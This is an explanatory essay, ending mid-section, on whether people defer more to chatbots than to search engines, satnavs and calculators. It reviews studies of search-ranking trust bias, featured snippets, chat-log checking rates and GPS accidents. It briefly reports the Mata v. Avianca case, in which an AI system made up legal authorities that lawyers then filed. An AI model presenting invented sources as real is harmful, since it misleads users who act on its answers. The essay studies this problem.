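# Do chatbots invite more deference than search engines, GPS and expert systems?

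## What counts as deferring to a tool, and who says chatbots get more of it?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT answer questions in ordinary prose. Each one runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from a huge body of text to predict which words come next. The model composes a new answer to every question, and some of those answers are wrong. Older tools made mistakes too: search engines led people to bad web pages, and satellite navigation sent drivers the wrong way. Critics often claim that people defer more to chatbots, believing them more readily than they ever believed a search engine or satnav and checking them less. Deferring to a tool means adopting its output as one's own answer or action without an independent check.

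The claim matters most to people who think AI is dangerous because it is incompetent. (The better-known fear is that AI will be dangerous because it is very capable.) Incompetence alone hurts nobody. A wrong answer that the reader laughs at, or looks up and discards, costs a few minutes. For real harm, someone has to act on it. Roughly:

expected harm = number of questions × chance that an answer is wrong × chance that the user acts on a wrong answer × cost of acting on it

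The claim about deference concerns the third factor, how often users catch mistakes. A fairly good chatbot whose users catch almost none of its mistakes can do more damage than a sloppy one whose users catch nearly all of them. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) cites *Mata v. Avianca*, a well-known case in which nobody caught the mistake in time. Lawyers submitted legal authorities that an AI system had made up, and a US federal court sanctioned them. Searching a legal database would have exposed the problem.

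### Where the claim comes from

The worry predates ChatGPT, which appeared in November 2022. In *The dilemma of the direct answer*, Potthast, Hagen and Stein (2020) traced how search engines had moved from compiling sources that match a query towards a kind of "oracle machinery", which recommends a single source or extracts an answer from it. Users appear to prefer direct answers, but Potthast and his co-authors argued that the drawbacks, for users and for the engineers who build the systems, are greater than they first seem. *Featured Snippets and their Influence on Users' Credibility Judgements* (Bink, Zimmerman and Elsweiler, 2022) quotes their description of the trade-off as one between "convenience and user experience" and "accuracy and retrievability". This argument concerns what users give up, and doesn't establish that they believe direct answers more readily.

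Shah and Bender (2022) argue in *Situating Search* that chatbots invite more deference than search engines. Chirag Shah, an information scientist, and Emily Bender, a linguist, both at the University of Washington, were replying to proposals from Google to build search around a language model that would answer the way an expert does. Language models, they wrote, are not trustworthy sources of information, "even as sounding conversational makes people more likely to trust them". They also thought such a system would come across as too authoritative, because an answer seems more final than a pointer to further reading. Their low opinion of what language models can do dates from 2021, and the models have changed greatly since then, but their claim about users doesn't depend on that opinion.

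Shah and Bender show how error can lead to harm with an example from a 2021 paper on the safety of conversational AI by Emily Dinan and colleagues. A user tells a chatbot that he takes OxyContin, an opioid painkiller, for back pain, and asks how many drinks he can have that night. Shah and Bender attribute the danger to the combination of a wrong answer, its seeming confidence, and the lack of an easy way for the user to trace where it came from. Removing any one of these would probably reduce the danger.

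Another of their examples comes from an interview that the University of Washington (2022) published. Bender described a friend who sat through a long hold to speak to a nurse, who couldn't help because the friend had the wrong health plan. A website that just gave links, Bender said, would have made the different plans easy to spot. In *Conversational Search* (2020), the report of a research seminar, Hamed Zamani of Microsoft and his co-authors observed that search engines often handle a vague query by showing documents that fit several of its meanings. A voice assistant or a small screen has no room to do this.

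In 2022, little of the evidence behind these claims bore on a comparison between chatbots and other tools. *Situating Search* is a perspective paper with no experiment. To support the claim that a conversational manner raises trust, Shah and Bender cite Dinan's paper, which offers a framework for anticipating safety problems, and a 2018 study by Theo Araujo of how human-like design cues affect people's perceptions of a chatbot and the company that runs it. Neither tested whether people accept the same mistake more often from a chatbot than from a search engine. Shah and Bender also concede that ranked lists mislead people, for instance when a page full of stereotypes gives the impression that everyone thinks that way. They defend the list by arguing that a user who sees an array of results "is positioned to ask" where they come from and what is missing, but whether users do ask is an empirical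 question.

Bender told MIT Technology Review (2022) that it is "infantilizing" to suppose that people get information by asking an expert and having the expert just hand it over. This part of the objection would stand even if every chatbot user checked every answer, so evidence about deference can't settle it.

Shah and Bender describe the three features that critics usually blame for extra deference. The user receives a single answer, possibly synthesized from several sources. The answer comes from what they call a disembodied voice. That voice seems to have access to "all the world's knowledge", in that the system will take a question on any subject. The suspicion about voice goes back at least to ELIZA, a conversational program of the 1960s. Shah and Bender think that sounding like a person makes a system more trusted and that not being a person makes it look objective. Both effects could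 occur, in different users or in the same user at different times, but they would call for different remedies.

### A dissent about gullibility

The French cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier doubts that people are as gullible as such warnings assume. His review of evidence from psychology and the social sciences, *How Gullible Are We?* (2017), rejects the old idea that people accept harmful messages because they are "unduly deferent". He argues that creatures that believed whatever others told them would have fared badly, so reasonably well-adapted humans should be vigilant. In his reading, experiments support this by showing that people compare a message with what they already believe and adjust their trust to how competent and well-meaning the source seems. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, said that, in Mercier's view, people are, if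 anything, much too hard to influence.

Mercier was writing about communication in general, years before the current chatbots, so his review isn't direct evidence about them. But it does mean that someone who claims chatbots get unusual deference can't simply appeal to the public's gullibility and has to identify something about chatbots that defeats people's ordinary checks. *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (2026) proposes that the process of making chatbots useful may also give them characteristics that get past the mechanisms people evolved for judging incoming information. The philosopher P. D. Magnus makes a more modest case in *On trusting chatbots* (2025), which surveys the strategies people use with familiar sources and argues that chatbots pose a novel challenge to those strategies.

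The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because people can compare a message with their background beliefs only if they have relevant ones, and they mostly ask about things they don't know. They then have to judge the source, and chatbots and older tools show them different things when they do. If Mercier is right, chatbot users should still catch mistakes on subjects they know well, but his account makes no firm prediction about unfamiliar subjects, for either chatbots or search engines.

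### What each tool hands over

A search engine gives a ranked list of links, and the user picks among them. A satnav gives an instruction, such as "turn left in 200 metres", and a calculator gives a number. An expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from human experts in one field, gives a recommendation, such as a diagnosis or a drug. A chatbot writes text that may contain any of these, along with reasons, caveats and a friendly remark.

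UW Information School's *The future of search* uses frying pans to illustrate the difference between the ends of that range. Someone who searches for the best nonstick skillet clicks through the results one by one, while someone who asks a language model for the best one under $40 gets a summary drawn from popular sites.

These differences make deference hard to compare across tools. A driver either takes the left turn or doesn't, but a list of ten links has no single output to adopt. A user can defer to it in at least two ways, by clicking the top link because it is ranked first or by believing what the clicked page claims. A chatbot's text may contain twenty claims, of which the user adopts three. The line between the tools has also blurred, since search engines were showing direct answers in boxes, which Google calls featured snippets, well before they added chatbots. Bink and colleagues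 cite an estimate that these appeared in 13% to 27% of searches.

### Four meanings of "more deference"

People who say that chatbots get more deference may mean that users report more trust in them. This stated trust is easy to collect with a survey or rating scale, but it is an attitude, whereas reliance is a behaviour. Biswas and Lin point out that human factors research has long distinguished between the two. A student can rate a chatbot as unreliable and still paste its answer into an essay because the essay is due. Algorithm aversion, a tendency to rate advice lower because it came from a machine, can also lower ratings without changing behaviour.

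A more serious kind of deference is over-reliance, or following the tool when it is wrong. To measure it, a researcher has to know the right answers and make sure some of the tool's outputs are wrong.

The claim may instead be that people check less. *Blending Queries and Conversations* (2025), a study of people who used web search and a chat system, describes a participant who accepted an answer with the words "That actually sounds logical, so with that, it's basically already answered." This anecdote shows that the behaviour exists, but not how common it is.

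Biswas and Lin studied logs of real conversations with several chatbots. They used a language model to sort 368,644 user replies to checkable claims or recommendations. Replies counted as checking if the user asked for a source or confirmation, challenging if the user disputed the answer, and accepting if the user carried on without visibly doing either. Checking and challenging together made up 28.7% of the replies.

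The 71% figure from chat logs doesn't establish that users defer to chatbots 71% of the time. The logs don't record what happens outside the chat, so a user who confirmed the answer in another tab before returning counts as accepting it, which overstates deference. Counting "Are you sure?" as a check may understate deference, because the reply comes from the same system that made the claim and is hardly independent. There is also no comparable figure for search engines, since people don't argue with a page of links. A low rate of checking isn't always a fault, either, as redoing a calculator's long division by hand is mostly a waste of time.

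The last meaning is that people hand over more decisions. A driver uses a satnav to choose a route, and a shopkeeper uses a calculator to do sums. The same people may ask a chatbot for help with both, and also with a letter to the landlord or a rash on the arm. This kind of deference can grow while the other three stay the same or shrink. Someone who becomes twice as careful with each answer but asks five times as many questions will still act on more mistakes than before.

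### Putting numbers on it

Two of the quantities that researchers use have simple definitions. Over-reliance is a share:

over-reliance = wrong outputs that users adopt ÷ wrong outputs that users see

Discernment is a difference:

discernment = average credibility rating of true statements − average credibility rating of false statements

Over-reliance is the share of a tool's wrong answers that people accept. If a study finds that people took a chatbot's answer 85% of the time, but doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones, it doesn't show whether they over-relied on it. The chatbot may have been right every time they accepted its answer. Discernment, the gap between a person's average ratings of true and false statements, doesn't depend on their general level of trust. Suppose, on a scale of 0 to 100, that one reader gives true statements 80 on average and false ones 70, while a warier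 reader gives them 55 and 25. The first reader trusts more, but the second discerns better, with a gap of 30 points rather than 10. A warning label that took 20 points off every rating would make both readers more sceptical without making either better at telling true from false.

Deferring too little is also a failure. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a randomized trial in which physicians with access to OpenAI's language model GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, against 74% for those without it, a difference well within chance. The model alone scored 92%. Perhaps the physicians overrode good suggestions or asked poor questions. Either way, they did not simply copy the model, which would have raised their scores. The same review reports that the accuracy of people reading medical images fell sharply when AI suggestions were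 wrong, so professionals do not consistently defer too much or too little.

Most confusion about chatbots and deference comes from failing to distinguish how often a tool errs from how often people follow it. In an invented example, two tools each handle 100 cases, and users follow both 90% of the time, whether the tool is right or wrong. The more accurate tool errs in 5 cases and the less accurate one in 30. The last row of the table keeps these error rates but assumes that users have grown suspicious of the less accurate tool and adopt only half of its errors.

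| Tool (invented figures) | Wrong outputs per 100 | Over-reliance | Errors adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful tool | 5 | 90% | 4.5 |
| Careless tool | 30 | 90% | 27 |
| Careless tool, suspicious users | 30 | 50% | 15 |

In the first two rows, users defer equally to both tools but end up with six times as many mistakes from the error-prone one. In the last row, they defer far less to the error-prone tool but still pick up more than three times as many errors from it as from the more accurate one. So a finding that chatbot users end up with more wrong answers than search users doesn't establish that they are more deferential, because the chatbot may simply have been wrong more often.

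### The same error in both tools

A fair test of deference therefore puts the same error in both tools. If one group instead uses a live chatbot and another a live search engine, comparing their answers is a good way to decide which tool to recommend. But those answers reflect the tool and the user together, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

Bink and colleagues ran a more tightly controlled study, though it tested featured snippets rather than chatbots. They asked 96 people in the United Kingdom medical questions, such as whether traction helps low back pain, before and after showing them a page of search results. Some pages had ten ordinary results. Others had a boxed answer at the top, which the researchers chose to be correct, incorrect or contrary to what the participant had said beforehand. They used systematic reviews of the clinical evidence to determine which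 answers were correct, and balanced the results, five correct and five incorrect, to avoid swaying people either way. Wrong or contradicting answers in the box led to more harmful decisions. Because the researchers controlled the box, they could compare a wrong answer with a right one in the same place, and a poor performance by the search engine could not explain the result.

Matching the error across tools can make a comparison unfair when one of the tools is a list of links. Suppose an experimenter plants a false claim in a chatbot's answer and gives the search group a single link to a page with the same claim. The errors match, but the search group has lost the other links, which Shah and Bender think protect people. It's better to match the false claim and otherwise leave each tool as it normally is, so that the search user sees nine other results and the chatbot user sees whatever links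 the chatbot usually supplies. Some chatbot errors have no equivalent in search. A search engine can rank a misleading page about a court case first, but it doesn't write an opinion from a court that never heard the case, so there may be no fair comparison for mistakes of that kind.

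## How much did people defer to ranked search results?

A search engine can influence even people who never accept a claim just because it appears in the results. It picks ten pages out of millions and ranks them, and people mostly choose from the top of that list. *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago* (Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski, 2018) cites a 2014 estimate that the first result alone took 31% of all clicks and the first five took more than two thirds.

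People who click near the top of a results page may not be deferring to the ranking. Search engines are designed to put the best page first, so someone who judged every link on its merits would also click mostly on the high ones. Keane, O'Brien and Smyth (2008), in *Are People Biased in Their Use of Search Engines?*, had 14 students rank results from shuffled lists by how likely they would be to select them. The students' average ranking agreed closely with Google's. To tell deference from good judgement, researchers have to put worse results at the top and see whether people still choose them.

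### Turning the results upside down

Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues (2007), in *In Google we trust*, used an eye tracker to record where college students looked on the screen during ten search tasks each. One group saw Google's results in their normal order, a second saw the top two swapped, and a third saw the whole page reversed. The students strongly favoured links near the top, even when the abstracts (the title and short extract shown for each link) were less relevant. When the results were worse, students examined them more closely but still succeeded less often than usual.

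*Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2007) gives more detail on what appears to be the same experiment, as the two papers share five authors and the same three conditions. The students typed their own queries into what looked like ordinary Google, but a proxy server rearranged the results before they saw them. They searched for facts, such as who discovered the first modern antibiotic, and for particular pages, such as the homepage of Michael Jordan, the statistician. Twenty-two students took part in this phase, and the eye tracker produced usable data for 16.

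The top two links provide the cleanest test because students looked at both about equally often. Judges who hadn't taken part in the searches decided which of the two abstracts was more relevant. On the normal and swapped pages combined, students who clicked exactly one of the two links chose the more relevant one 34 times out of 36 when it came first and 9 times out of 24 when it came second. Joachims and his co-authors called this preference for the first link "trust bias".

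The reversed pages show the limits of that bias. Students noticed that the top results were poor and clicked further down, moving the average position of a clicked link from 2.66 to 4.03. But this was only about a quarter of the shift needed to reach the results they had chosen before, which would have put the average at about position 8.

### Did people become less deferential?

In April 2016, Schultheiß and colleagues repeated the experiment with 25 students at a German university. Position still had more influence than relevance on where the students looked, but their clicks depended much more on relevance. Google's top-ranked result got about 80% of first clicks when it was at the top and about 50% when it was at the bottom, below nine other results. The students spent an average of 37.6 seconds per task on the reversed page, against 16.5 seconds on the normal one.

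The paper's title suggests that trust in Google had declined over ten years, which may be true, but the two experiments are weak evidence for it. Schultheiß and colleagues divided 25 students among three conditions, so each group had about eight people. Most studied library and information management or something similar, and the researchers acknowledge that courses on web searching may have affected what they clicked. The two studies also measured relevance differently. Pan's team used outside judges, whereas the German students rated the results themselves after each task. Schultheiß and colleagues consider this an improvement, but students who have just found the answer on a page have an obvious reason to call that page relevant.

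The kind of question may matter more than the year. Keane and colleagues ran a similar test in Dublin with 30 science undergraduates, who answered computing questions such as "Who invented Java?" When the results were reversed, Google's top-ranked result, now at the bottom, got 10% of first clicks, and the tenth-ranked result, now at the top, got 41%. Many pages name Java's inventor, so there is little reason to read to the bottom of the list, whereas half of the German tasks required finding one particular page.

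### Trust or just stopping early?

Guan and Cutrell (2007), in *An Eye Tracking Study of the Effect of Target Rank*, examined whether people missed the lower results or saw them and passed them over. They asked 18 people to find either a piece of information or a particular website, and varied the position of the best result. Across both kinds of task, the share who clicked on it fell from 84% when it came first to 11% when it came eighth. The table shows the results for the information tasks.

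| Position of the best result | Looked at it | Clicked on it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 89% |
| 2 | 94% | 33% |
| 4 | 89% | 17% |
| 5 | 44% | 17% |
| 7 | 39% | 6% |
| 8 | 22% | 0% |

Most people never saw the best result when it was low on the page. When it was in second or fourth place, nearly everyone saw it, but most clicked on something else. The sample was small (17% is three people), but the drop between first and second place is too large to be explained by a few odd choices. Guan and Cutrell suspected that people trusted the engine's ranking over their own sense of what was relevant.

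Keane and colleagues thought that people may favour the top results because they "satisfice", taking the first option that looks good enough instead of looking for the best one. Trust might have little to do with this preference. In support, they cite an earlier experiment by two of them, in which people favoured the top items even when the results appeared as a simple text list. Satisficing also fits their finding that some people sought out the good result at the bottom.

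People may click the top results because they trust Google's ranking, or because they start at the top of any list and stop early. The difference matters for a comparison with chatbots. People who trust Google could come to trust a chatbot in the same way, but a habit of reading lists from the top can't carry over to a tool that doesn't produce a list. The click data don't separate the two explanations, and both probably contribute.

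A click is also a fairly weak form of deference, because it takes only a few seconds and a user who finds a bad page can go back. None of these experiments shows that people believed what they read after clicking.

### When the results are wrong

In *The Positive and Negative Influence of Search Results on People's Decisions*, Pogacar, Ghenai and colleagues (2017) tested what people concluded from search results. They begin with the case of Wei Zexi, a Chinese student with a rare cancer. He used the search engine Baidu to find a hospital offering an experimental treatment, apparently through an advertisement. His family reportedly spent 200,000 yuan on the treatment. It didn't help, and he died in April 2016, aged 21.

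In the experiment, 60 students judged whether each of ten medical treatments helps, doesn't help or has inconclusive evidence. The researchers took the right answers from systematic reviews and chose only treatments that clearly help or clearly don't, so "inconclusive" was always wrong. Students judged two of the treatments without any search results. For each of the other eight, they saw a page of ten results, with either eight correct and two incorrect or the reverse.

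Without search results, the students got 43% of the answers right. They got 65% right with mostly correct results and 23% with mostly incorrect ones. When asked whether cinnamon helps diabetes (it doesn't), half of those who answered without search results were right, but none of the 24 who saw mostly incorrect results were.

When most of the search results were wrong, about 38% of decisions were the opposite of the truth, and so agreed with most of the results. But 20% of unaided decisions were also the opposite of the truth, so the results account for about 18 percentage points, which is a rough estimate of over-reliance on search. The share of "inconclusive" answers barely changed (37% unaided, about 39% with mostly wrong results), so on balance the wrong results replaced right answers with their opposites and didn't just leave people unsure.

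The experiment's page, with eight wrong results out of ten, is close to what people may see when they search for an ineffective treatment. Pogacar and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of a major search engine in which, on average, about 81% of the top ten results for medical treatments said the treatment helped.

Hugo Mercier's account of vigilance would predict that people who know a subject resist bad information about it, and there is some evidence for this. When most of the search results were wrong, students who said they knew a treatment well were right 34% of the time, compared with 20% for the rest. But the researchers chose that split after looking at the data, and even the students who said they knew the treatment well did no better than people who hadn't searched.

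### Order alone, and the answer in the box

Whereas Pogacar's team changed what was on the page, Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson changed only the order of the results in a 2015 paper on what they called the search engine manipulation effect. Across five experiments, 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India researched political candidates on a mock search engine. Every group could reach the same thirty or so web pages, but some groups saw the pages favouring one candidate first, and others saw those favouring the rival first. Biased rankings shifted voting preferences by 20% or more. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, a later replication, puts the largest shift at 80%, in some demographic groups.

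*The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, from the same line of research, describes the usual measure of these shifts as the percentage increase in the number of people voting for the favoured candidate, starting from an even split. A shift of 20% means that a candidate with 50 supporters out of 100 ends up with 60, and a shift of 80% means 90.

The American participants were mostly choosing between candidates for prime minister of Australia, whom they knew almost nothing about. This made it easy to keep them undecided, but it also made them about as easy to influence as voters can be. Real voters also have parties, friends and newspapers to inform them. The experiments can't measure over-reliance because there was no right answer. They show that the order of results can change opinions as well as clicks, at least when people have little else to go on. With thirty results, the order also largely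 determines which pages people read.

Featured snippets went further than ranking by singling out one answer and putting it above the links, where search engines now often put an AI summary. Pogacar's team filled eight of the ten places on a page with wrong results, but in the experiment by Bink and colleagues, a single wrong answer in the snippet made decisions more harmful even with five correct pages directly below it.

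In *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, Epstein, Lee and colleagues (2022) report three experiments with 1,736 Americans. They tested how much political opinions and votes shift when people get "the answer", either in a box above the search results or aloud from a voice assistant. They describe the effect as a new form of influence, distinct from biased rankings.

### Searching as a way of checking

In the cases discussed so far, the search engine was the source of the error. People also use search engines to check information from other sources. A comparison of tools needs to account for this, because a chatbot user who doubts an answer may well turn to a search engine.

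Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) report five experiments in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*. They showed Americans recent news articles, encouraged some participants to search online before judging whether the articles were true, and compared the judgments with professional fact-checkers' verdicts. In the second, third and fourth experiments, the same people judged an article before and after searching. The first and fifth compared separate groups.

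| Study | Change in share calling false articles true | Change in share calling true articles true |
|---|---|---|
| 1: recent news | +5.7 points | +7.2 points |
| 2: recent news, judged twice | +7.1 | +2.1 (within chance) |
| 3: same articles, 3 to 6 months later | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4: COVID-19 news | +6.7 | +3.0 (within chance) |
| 5: browsing tracked | +10.7 | +15.0 |

Searching made people more inclined to believe both true and false articles. In the first and fifth studies, belief in true articles rose a little more than belief in false ones, so people became slightly better at telling them apart. In the other three, belief in false articles rose more. But participants in those three studies judged each article twice, and they may have changed their minds for reasons unrelated to searching, so the first and fifth studies deserve more weight.

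The fifth study also recorded what people searched for and what Google showed them. Belief in false articles rose among people whose results included a substantial share of unreliable news sites, but not among people who saw only very reliable ones. When people pasted in the headline or web address of a false article, 77% of searches returned at least one unreliable source, compared with 21% of other searches. One article claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine". Of the searches that included that phrase, 63% returned unreliable results, while searches with "famine" alone returned none. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* (Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero, 2026) cites later work in which people who reused an article's vocabulary also got worse results and trusted false news more.

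A search like this isn't an independent check, because the user borrows the article's words and the search engine finds other sites that use them, some of which may have copied the story. Searching can also make people more sceptical. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people watched misleading videos and then searched the internet, which lowered their average credibility rating of the videos' content from 2.2 to 1.9. However, those viewers had started out sceptical, and rebuttals of a widely shared video may be easier to find than rebuttals of a two-day-old article.

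Searching can also make people more confident in what they know. In 2015, Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil reported nine experiments in which people who had looked up explanations online, such as how a zip works, then gave higher ratings to their ability to explain unrelated subjects. They seemed to mistake access to information for their own knowledge. People who feel well informed have less reason to check the next answer, although this confidence is not itself deference.

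### Trust in the order and trust in the selection

Search users trust the order of results when they try the top link first, and the selection when they treat the ten results as a fair sample of what there is to know. On a single page, a bad selection seems to do more harm than a bad order. In Pogacar's experiment, when most of the results were wrong, students were right 23% of the time whether the first correct page came first or third. When most were right, moving a correct page into first place raised accuracy from 59% to 70%, but that difference could be due to chance.

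People seem able to judge individual links. In *Trustworthiness Evaluations of Search Results* (2023), participants in three experiments rated the trustworthiness of individual search results for questions about COVID-19. Rank made no difference to their ratings of accurate results. They distrusted misinformation much more than accurate information, even when the misinformation ranked high. So the top link gets more clicks without getting higher ratings, and stated trust would be a poor guide to how people use a search engine.

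Judging the list as a whole is harder. Shah and Bender think a list lets people ask what is missing, but few people in these experiments seem to have done so. None of the students in Joachims and colleagues' study suspected that anyone had tampered with the results, even though some saw them in reverse order. In Epstein and Robertson's experiment with more than 2,000 Americans, only 8.6% recognised the bias in the rankings, and those who did shifted further towards the favoured candidate than those who didn't. Perhaps they noticed the bias because they had read more of the biased pages.

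Ranked results let users see the sources and compare them when they disagree. Even the worst results pages in Pogacar's study contained two correct results, one of them always in the top three. Students who reached the right answer clicked on 3.7 results on average, compared with 3.0 for those who chose the opposite of the truth. Careful people may simply click more, but the page gave them other sources to check.

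## How much did people defer to satellite navigation and calculators?

Satnavs and calculators give no sources or reasons, and they don't offer a choice of answers as a page of search results does. They also don't hold conversations, and few people think they understand the question. If people still accept mistakes from these tools, deference doesn't require a chatbot's conversational manner, though that manner might increase it.

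Most satnavs give spoken instructions, but this is not much like conversation because the driver can't ask why. Calculators are usually silent, so they are a clearer test of whether people defer to a machine that doesn't converse.

### A collection of navigation disasters

A woman in Belgium who was following her satnav to a nearby railway station ended up in Croatia. Stories like hers became common enough to get a nickname, "death by GPS". *Understanding "Death by GPS"* (Lin, Kuehl and colleagues, 2017) was the first systematic study of them.

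Police departments and American safety agencies had no database of such incidents, so the researchers collected news reports, a method used in public health to study rare accidents. They searched LexisNexis, a news database, for English-language stories published from 2010 onwards and found 408 relevant articles. After they removed opinion columns and repeat reports, 158 remained, each about a different incident.

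Two team members, both with degrees in geography and computer science, then classified each incident by type, seriousness, technological cause and other features. They tested their consistency on 40 articles that both read. Their agreement ranged from 0.69 to 0.95 depending on the feature, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

Crashes made up 90 of the 158 incidents. Fifty-one of these involved only one vehicle, which had often hit a wall, a guardrail or a low bridge. People got stuck in 31 incidents and made long detours in 25. Seven drivers travelled on the wrong side of the road, and five trespassed. In all, 52 people, two of them children, died in 44 or 45 of the incidents (the paper gives both figures).

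Lin and colleagues report that missing data about road characteristics contributed to over 24% of the incidents. That percentage excludes incidents whose technological cause the coders couldn't identify. The coders found a cause for about 120, and in 30 of those the map data lacked or misstated a physical feature of the road, such as its width or surface. Another 17 involved clearance height, which mostly matters to lorries. The maps correctly showed the road, but not that it was unsuitable for the vehicle.

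### What the driver could see

Following a wrong instruction is more understandable when the driver can't see anything that contradicts it. In one of Lin and colleagues' cases, a man was driving at night towards a motorway ramp that ran right beside a railway line. Following his device's instruction to turn right, he turned onto the tracks. That mistake was understandable, because the instruction could have meant either the ramp or the railway. But he then drove along the tracks for ten kilometres, though he could presumably have stopped and got out at any point. He jumped clear before an oncoming train destroyed the car.

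The device may help keep a mistake like this going. Satellite positioning is slightly inaccurate, so navigation software moves the vehicle's marker to the nearest road on the map. Lin and colleagues think this probably happened in three incidents in which people drove along railway tracks beside a road. A driver who checked the screen would have seen the car on the road instead of the tracks.

Drivers at Fairbanks International Airport in Alaska had much clearer warnings. *Impact of Device Reliability and Route Exposure on Navigational Performance*, by Kennedy, Bliss and Nunes, describes how Apple Maps gave a route to the terminal that included the main runway. Drivers had to pass several signs and a gate to follow it, yet so many did that the airport had to barricade the access road. *Preventing GPS-caused traffic chaos*, an article from the Swiss national research funder SNSF, describes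 drivers in Herisau, Switzerland, who follow their satnavs instead of the signs. Their cars and delivery vans get stranded on a steep gravel track that is closed to vehicles.

A Canadian couple in rural Nevada had fewer clues that their route was unsafe. They chose the "shortest path" option on their device, which sent them down a little-maintained road. They were stranded for 49 days, and the husband died. The road was real and may well have been the shortest, but the device didn't warn them that it was dangerous. A poor road can get worse gradually, with no sign or gate to mark the last safe place to turn round.

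Sometimes the instruction is correct but easy to misunderstand. A woman following her device at night reached a roundabout, where the instruction was to "take the first left turn". This referred to the first legal left turn, but the first one she came to was a freeway exit ramp, and she died driving the wrong way along it. In 2024, Google and Apple agreed to change their spoken prompts after a wrong-way collision on the A5 near Milton Keynes killed two drivers, according to *LOCAL KNOWLEDGE WINS*, an article in the taxi trade publication TaxiPoint.

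The airport drivers came closest to following directions blindly, because they had plain evidence that the route was wrong. The couple in Nevada may have had almost no such evidence until it was too late. Many of the other incidents involved no deference. In 21 of the fatal incidents, the driver was distracted, and one of these drivers killed a cyclist while zooming in on the map.

### Why the news reports give no rate

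Lin and colleagues' collection can't be used to calculate a rate of over-reliance, because it doesn't show how many wrong instructions drivers received. Drivers who notice a wrong instruction and ignore it don't make the news.

The survey in the TaxiPoint article gives some idea of how many wrong instructions go unreported. The RAC, a British motoring organisation, questioned 1,601 drivers, of whom 91% used satnavs. Of those users, 11% said that a satnav had directed them the wrong way along a one-way street. That is about 160 people, whereas Lin and colleagues found seven cases of wrong-way driving in several years of news. Some of the 160 may have misremembered or misread the map, and the article doesn't give the number who made the turn. But most wrong instructions probably don't lead to an accident.

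News reports also over-represent deaths, because newspapers prefer to cover serious accidents. But if a driver dies alone, there may be nobody to report that the satnav played a part. Lin and colleagues point out that these biases could offset each other, although nobody knows by how much.

Among incidents where the reports gave enough information to tell, 78% involved people from outside the area. One woman who drove into a swamp said, "I don't know the area at all, so I just thought it was okay". This fits the idea that people with less knowledge defer more. But people also use satnavs more when they are away from home, which would produce the same pattern even if they were equally careful everywhere.

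### Wrong instructions in the laboratory

Experiments can supply the missing number because the researcher decides when the device is wrong. Kennedy and colleagues describe an earlier driving-simulator study that two of them ran, in which a navigation aid gave five correct instructions and then told participants to make an illegal left turn. Clear signs prohibited the turn, but 79.5% of participants made it. Of those, 72.7% said they did so because of the device, or about 58% of all participants.

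The 79.5% figure directly measures over-reliance, though on a single instruction. It probably overstates what would happen on a real road, since an illegal turn in a simulator can't cause a real crash or a fine. It is also hard to tell whether the people who turned but didn't blame the device were relying on it, since some may have missed the signs.

Drivers miss road signs quite often. *How Trustworthy Is The Voice of Your GPS?*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a simulator experiment by David Large and Gary Burnett of the University of Nottingham, in which road signs pointed left at a junction while the satnav instructed drivers to turn right. Eight of the drivers who followed the satnav said they hadn't seen the road sign, which surprised the researchers because they had put it directly in front of the drivers.

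These eight may have trusted the satnav so much that they stopped looking at signs, or they may have been too busy listening to it to notice them. Another British experiment, which the NZ Herald reported, supports the second explanation. People following complicated satnav-style instructions drove faster and were less likely to notice pedestrians, although a single simple instruction had little effect. Either way, the driver makes the wrong turn, but an overloaded driver hasn't chosen the satnav over the sign.

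Drivers don't always follow the device, either. In *Effect of multiple traffic information sources on route choice*, another simulator study, participants preferred roadside descriptions of traffic over in-car route instructions. They mostly followed the roadside source even when the two conflicted. Perhaps they wanted to know the reason for a diversion, or thought the road authority knew more about the traffic.

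### A silent arrow against a human voice

*Feedback and Direction Sources Influence Navigation Decision Making on Experienced Routes* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2019) compared a satnav with human guides. Undergraduates learned simulated routes by driving each one three times, and most then confirmed that they knew the way. They drove the routes again with guidance that was sometimes wrong. The guidance came from a satnav display in the first experiment, a recording of a stranger in the second and a recording of a friend in the third. Half of the participants saw the correct turn after each junction. The table shows how often the other half turned the right way.

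| Source of guidance | Correct guidance | Wrong guidance | No guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satnav display | 87% | 52% | not tested |
| Stranger's voice | 72% | 64% | 83% |
| Friend's voice | 88% | 73% | 82% |

On routes they had just learned, participants without a satnav made errors at about 18% of junctions, while those with a satnav made errors at 48% when it was wrong. The wrong directions therefore seem to have added about 30 percentage points of error, though this is a rough estimate because the two figures come from different participants. Participants with a satnav also took longer to decide when it was wrong (0.91 seconds) than when it was right (0.76 seconds), which suggests that they sometimes noticed the conflict with their own memory and followed the satnav anyway.

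Wrong directions misled participants more when they came from the satnav than when they came from a friend. The satnav also misled them more than a stranger did, but that difference could be due to chance. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the satnav gave directions at every junction while the friend and stranger gave them at only about half, so participants in the later experiments had more practice at relying on themselves. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the view that people defer to a tool only if it sounds human.

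Feedback removed the effect. Participants who could see their mistakes were right about 70% of the time whether the satnav was right or wrong, which suggests that they had stopped paying attention to it. But they did no better overall than those without feedback, because avoiding the satnav's wrong directions this way also meant losing the benefit of its correct ones.

Telling people about errors in advance may influence them less than letting them experience the errors. Kennedy and colleagues told 41 students that a navigation aid was either 75% or 95% reliable, and found no significant difference in how they drove. They contrast this with a 1997 study by Barry Kantowitz and colleagues, whose participants received traffic information that was actually accurate 100%, 71% or 43% of the time. Participants' trust fell after they received inaccurate information and recovered after they received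 accurate information.

### What drivers say about it

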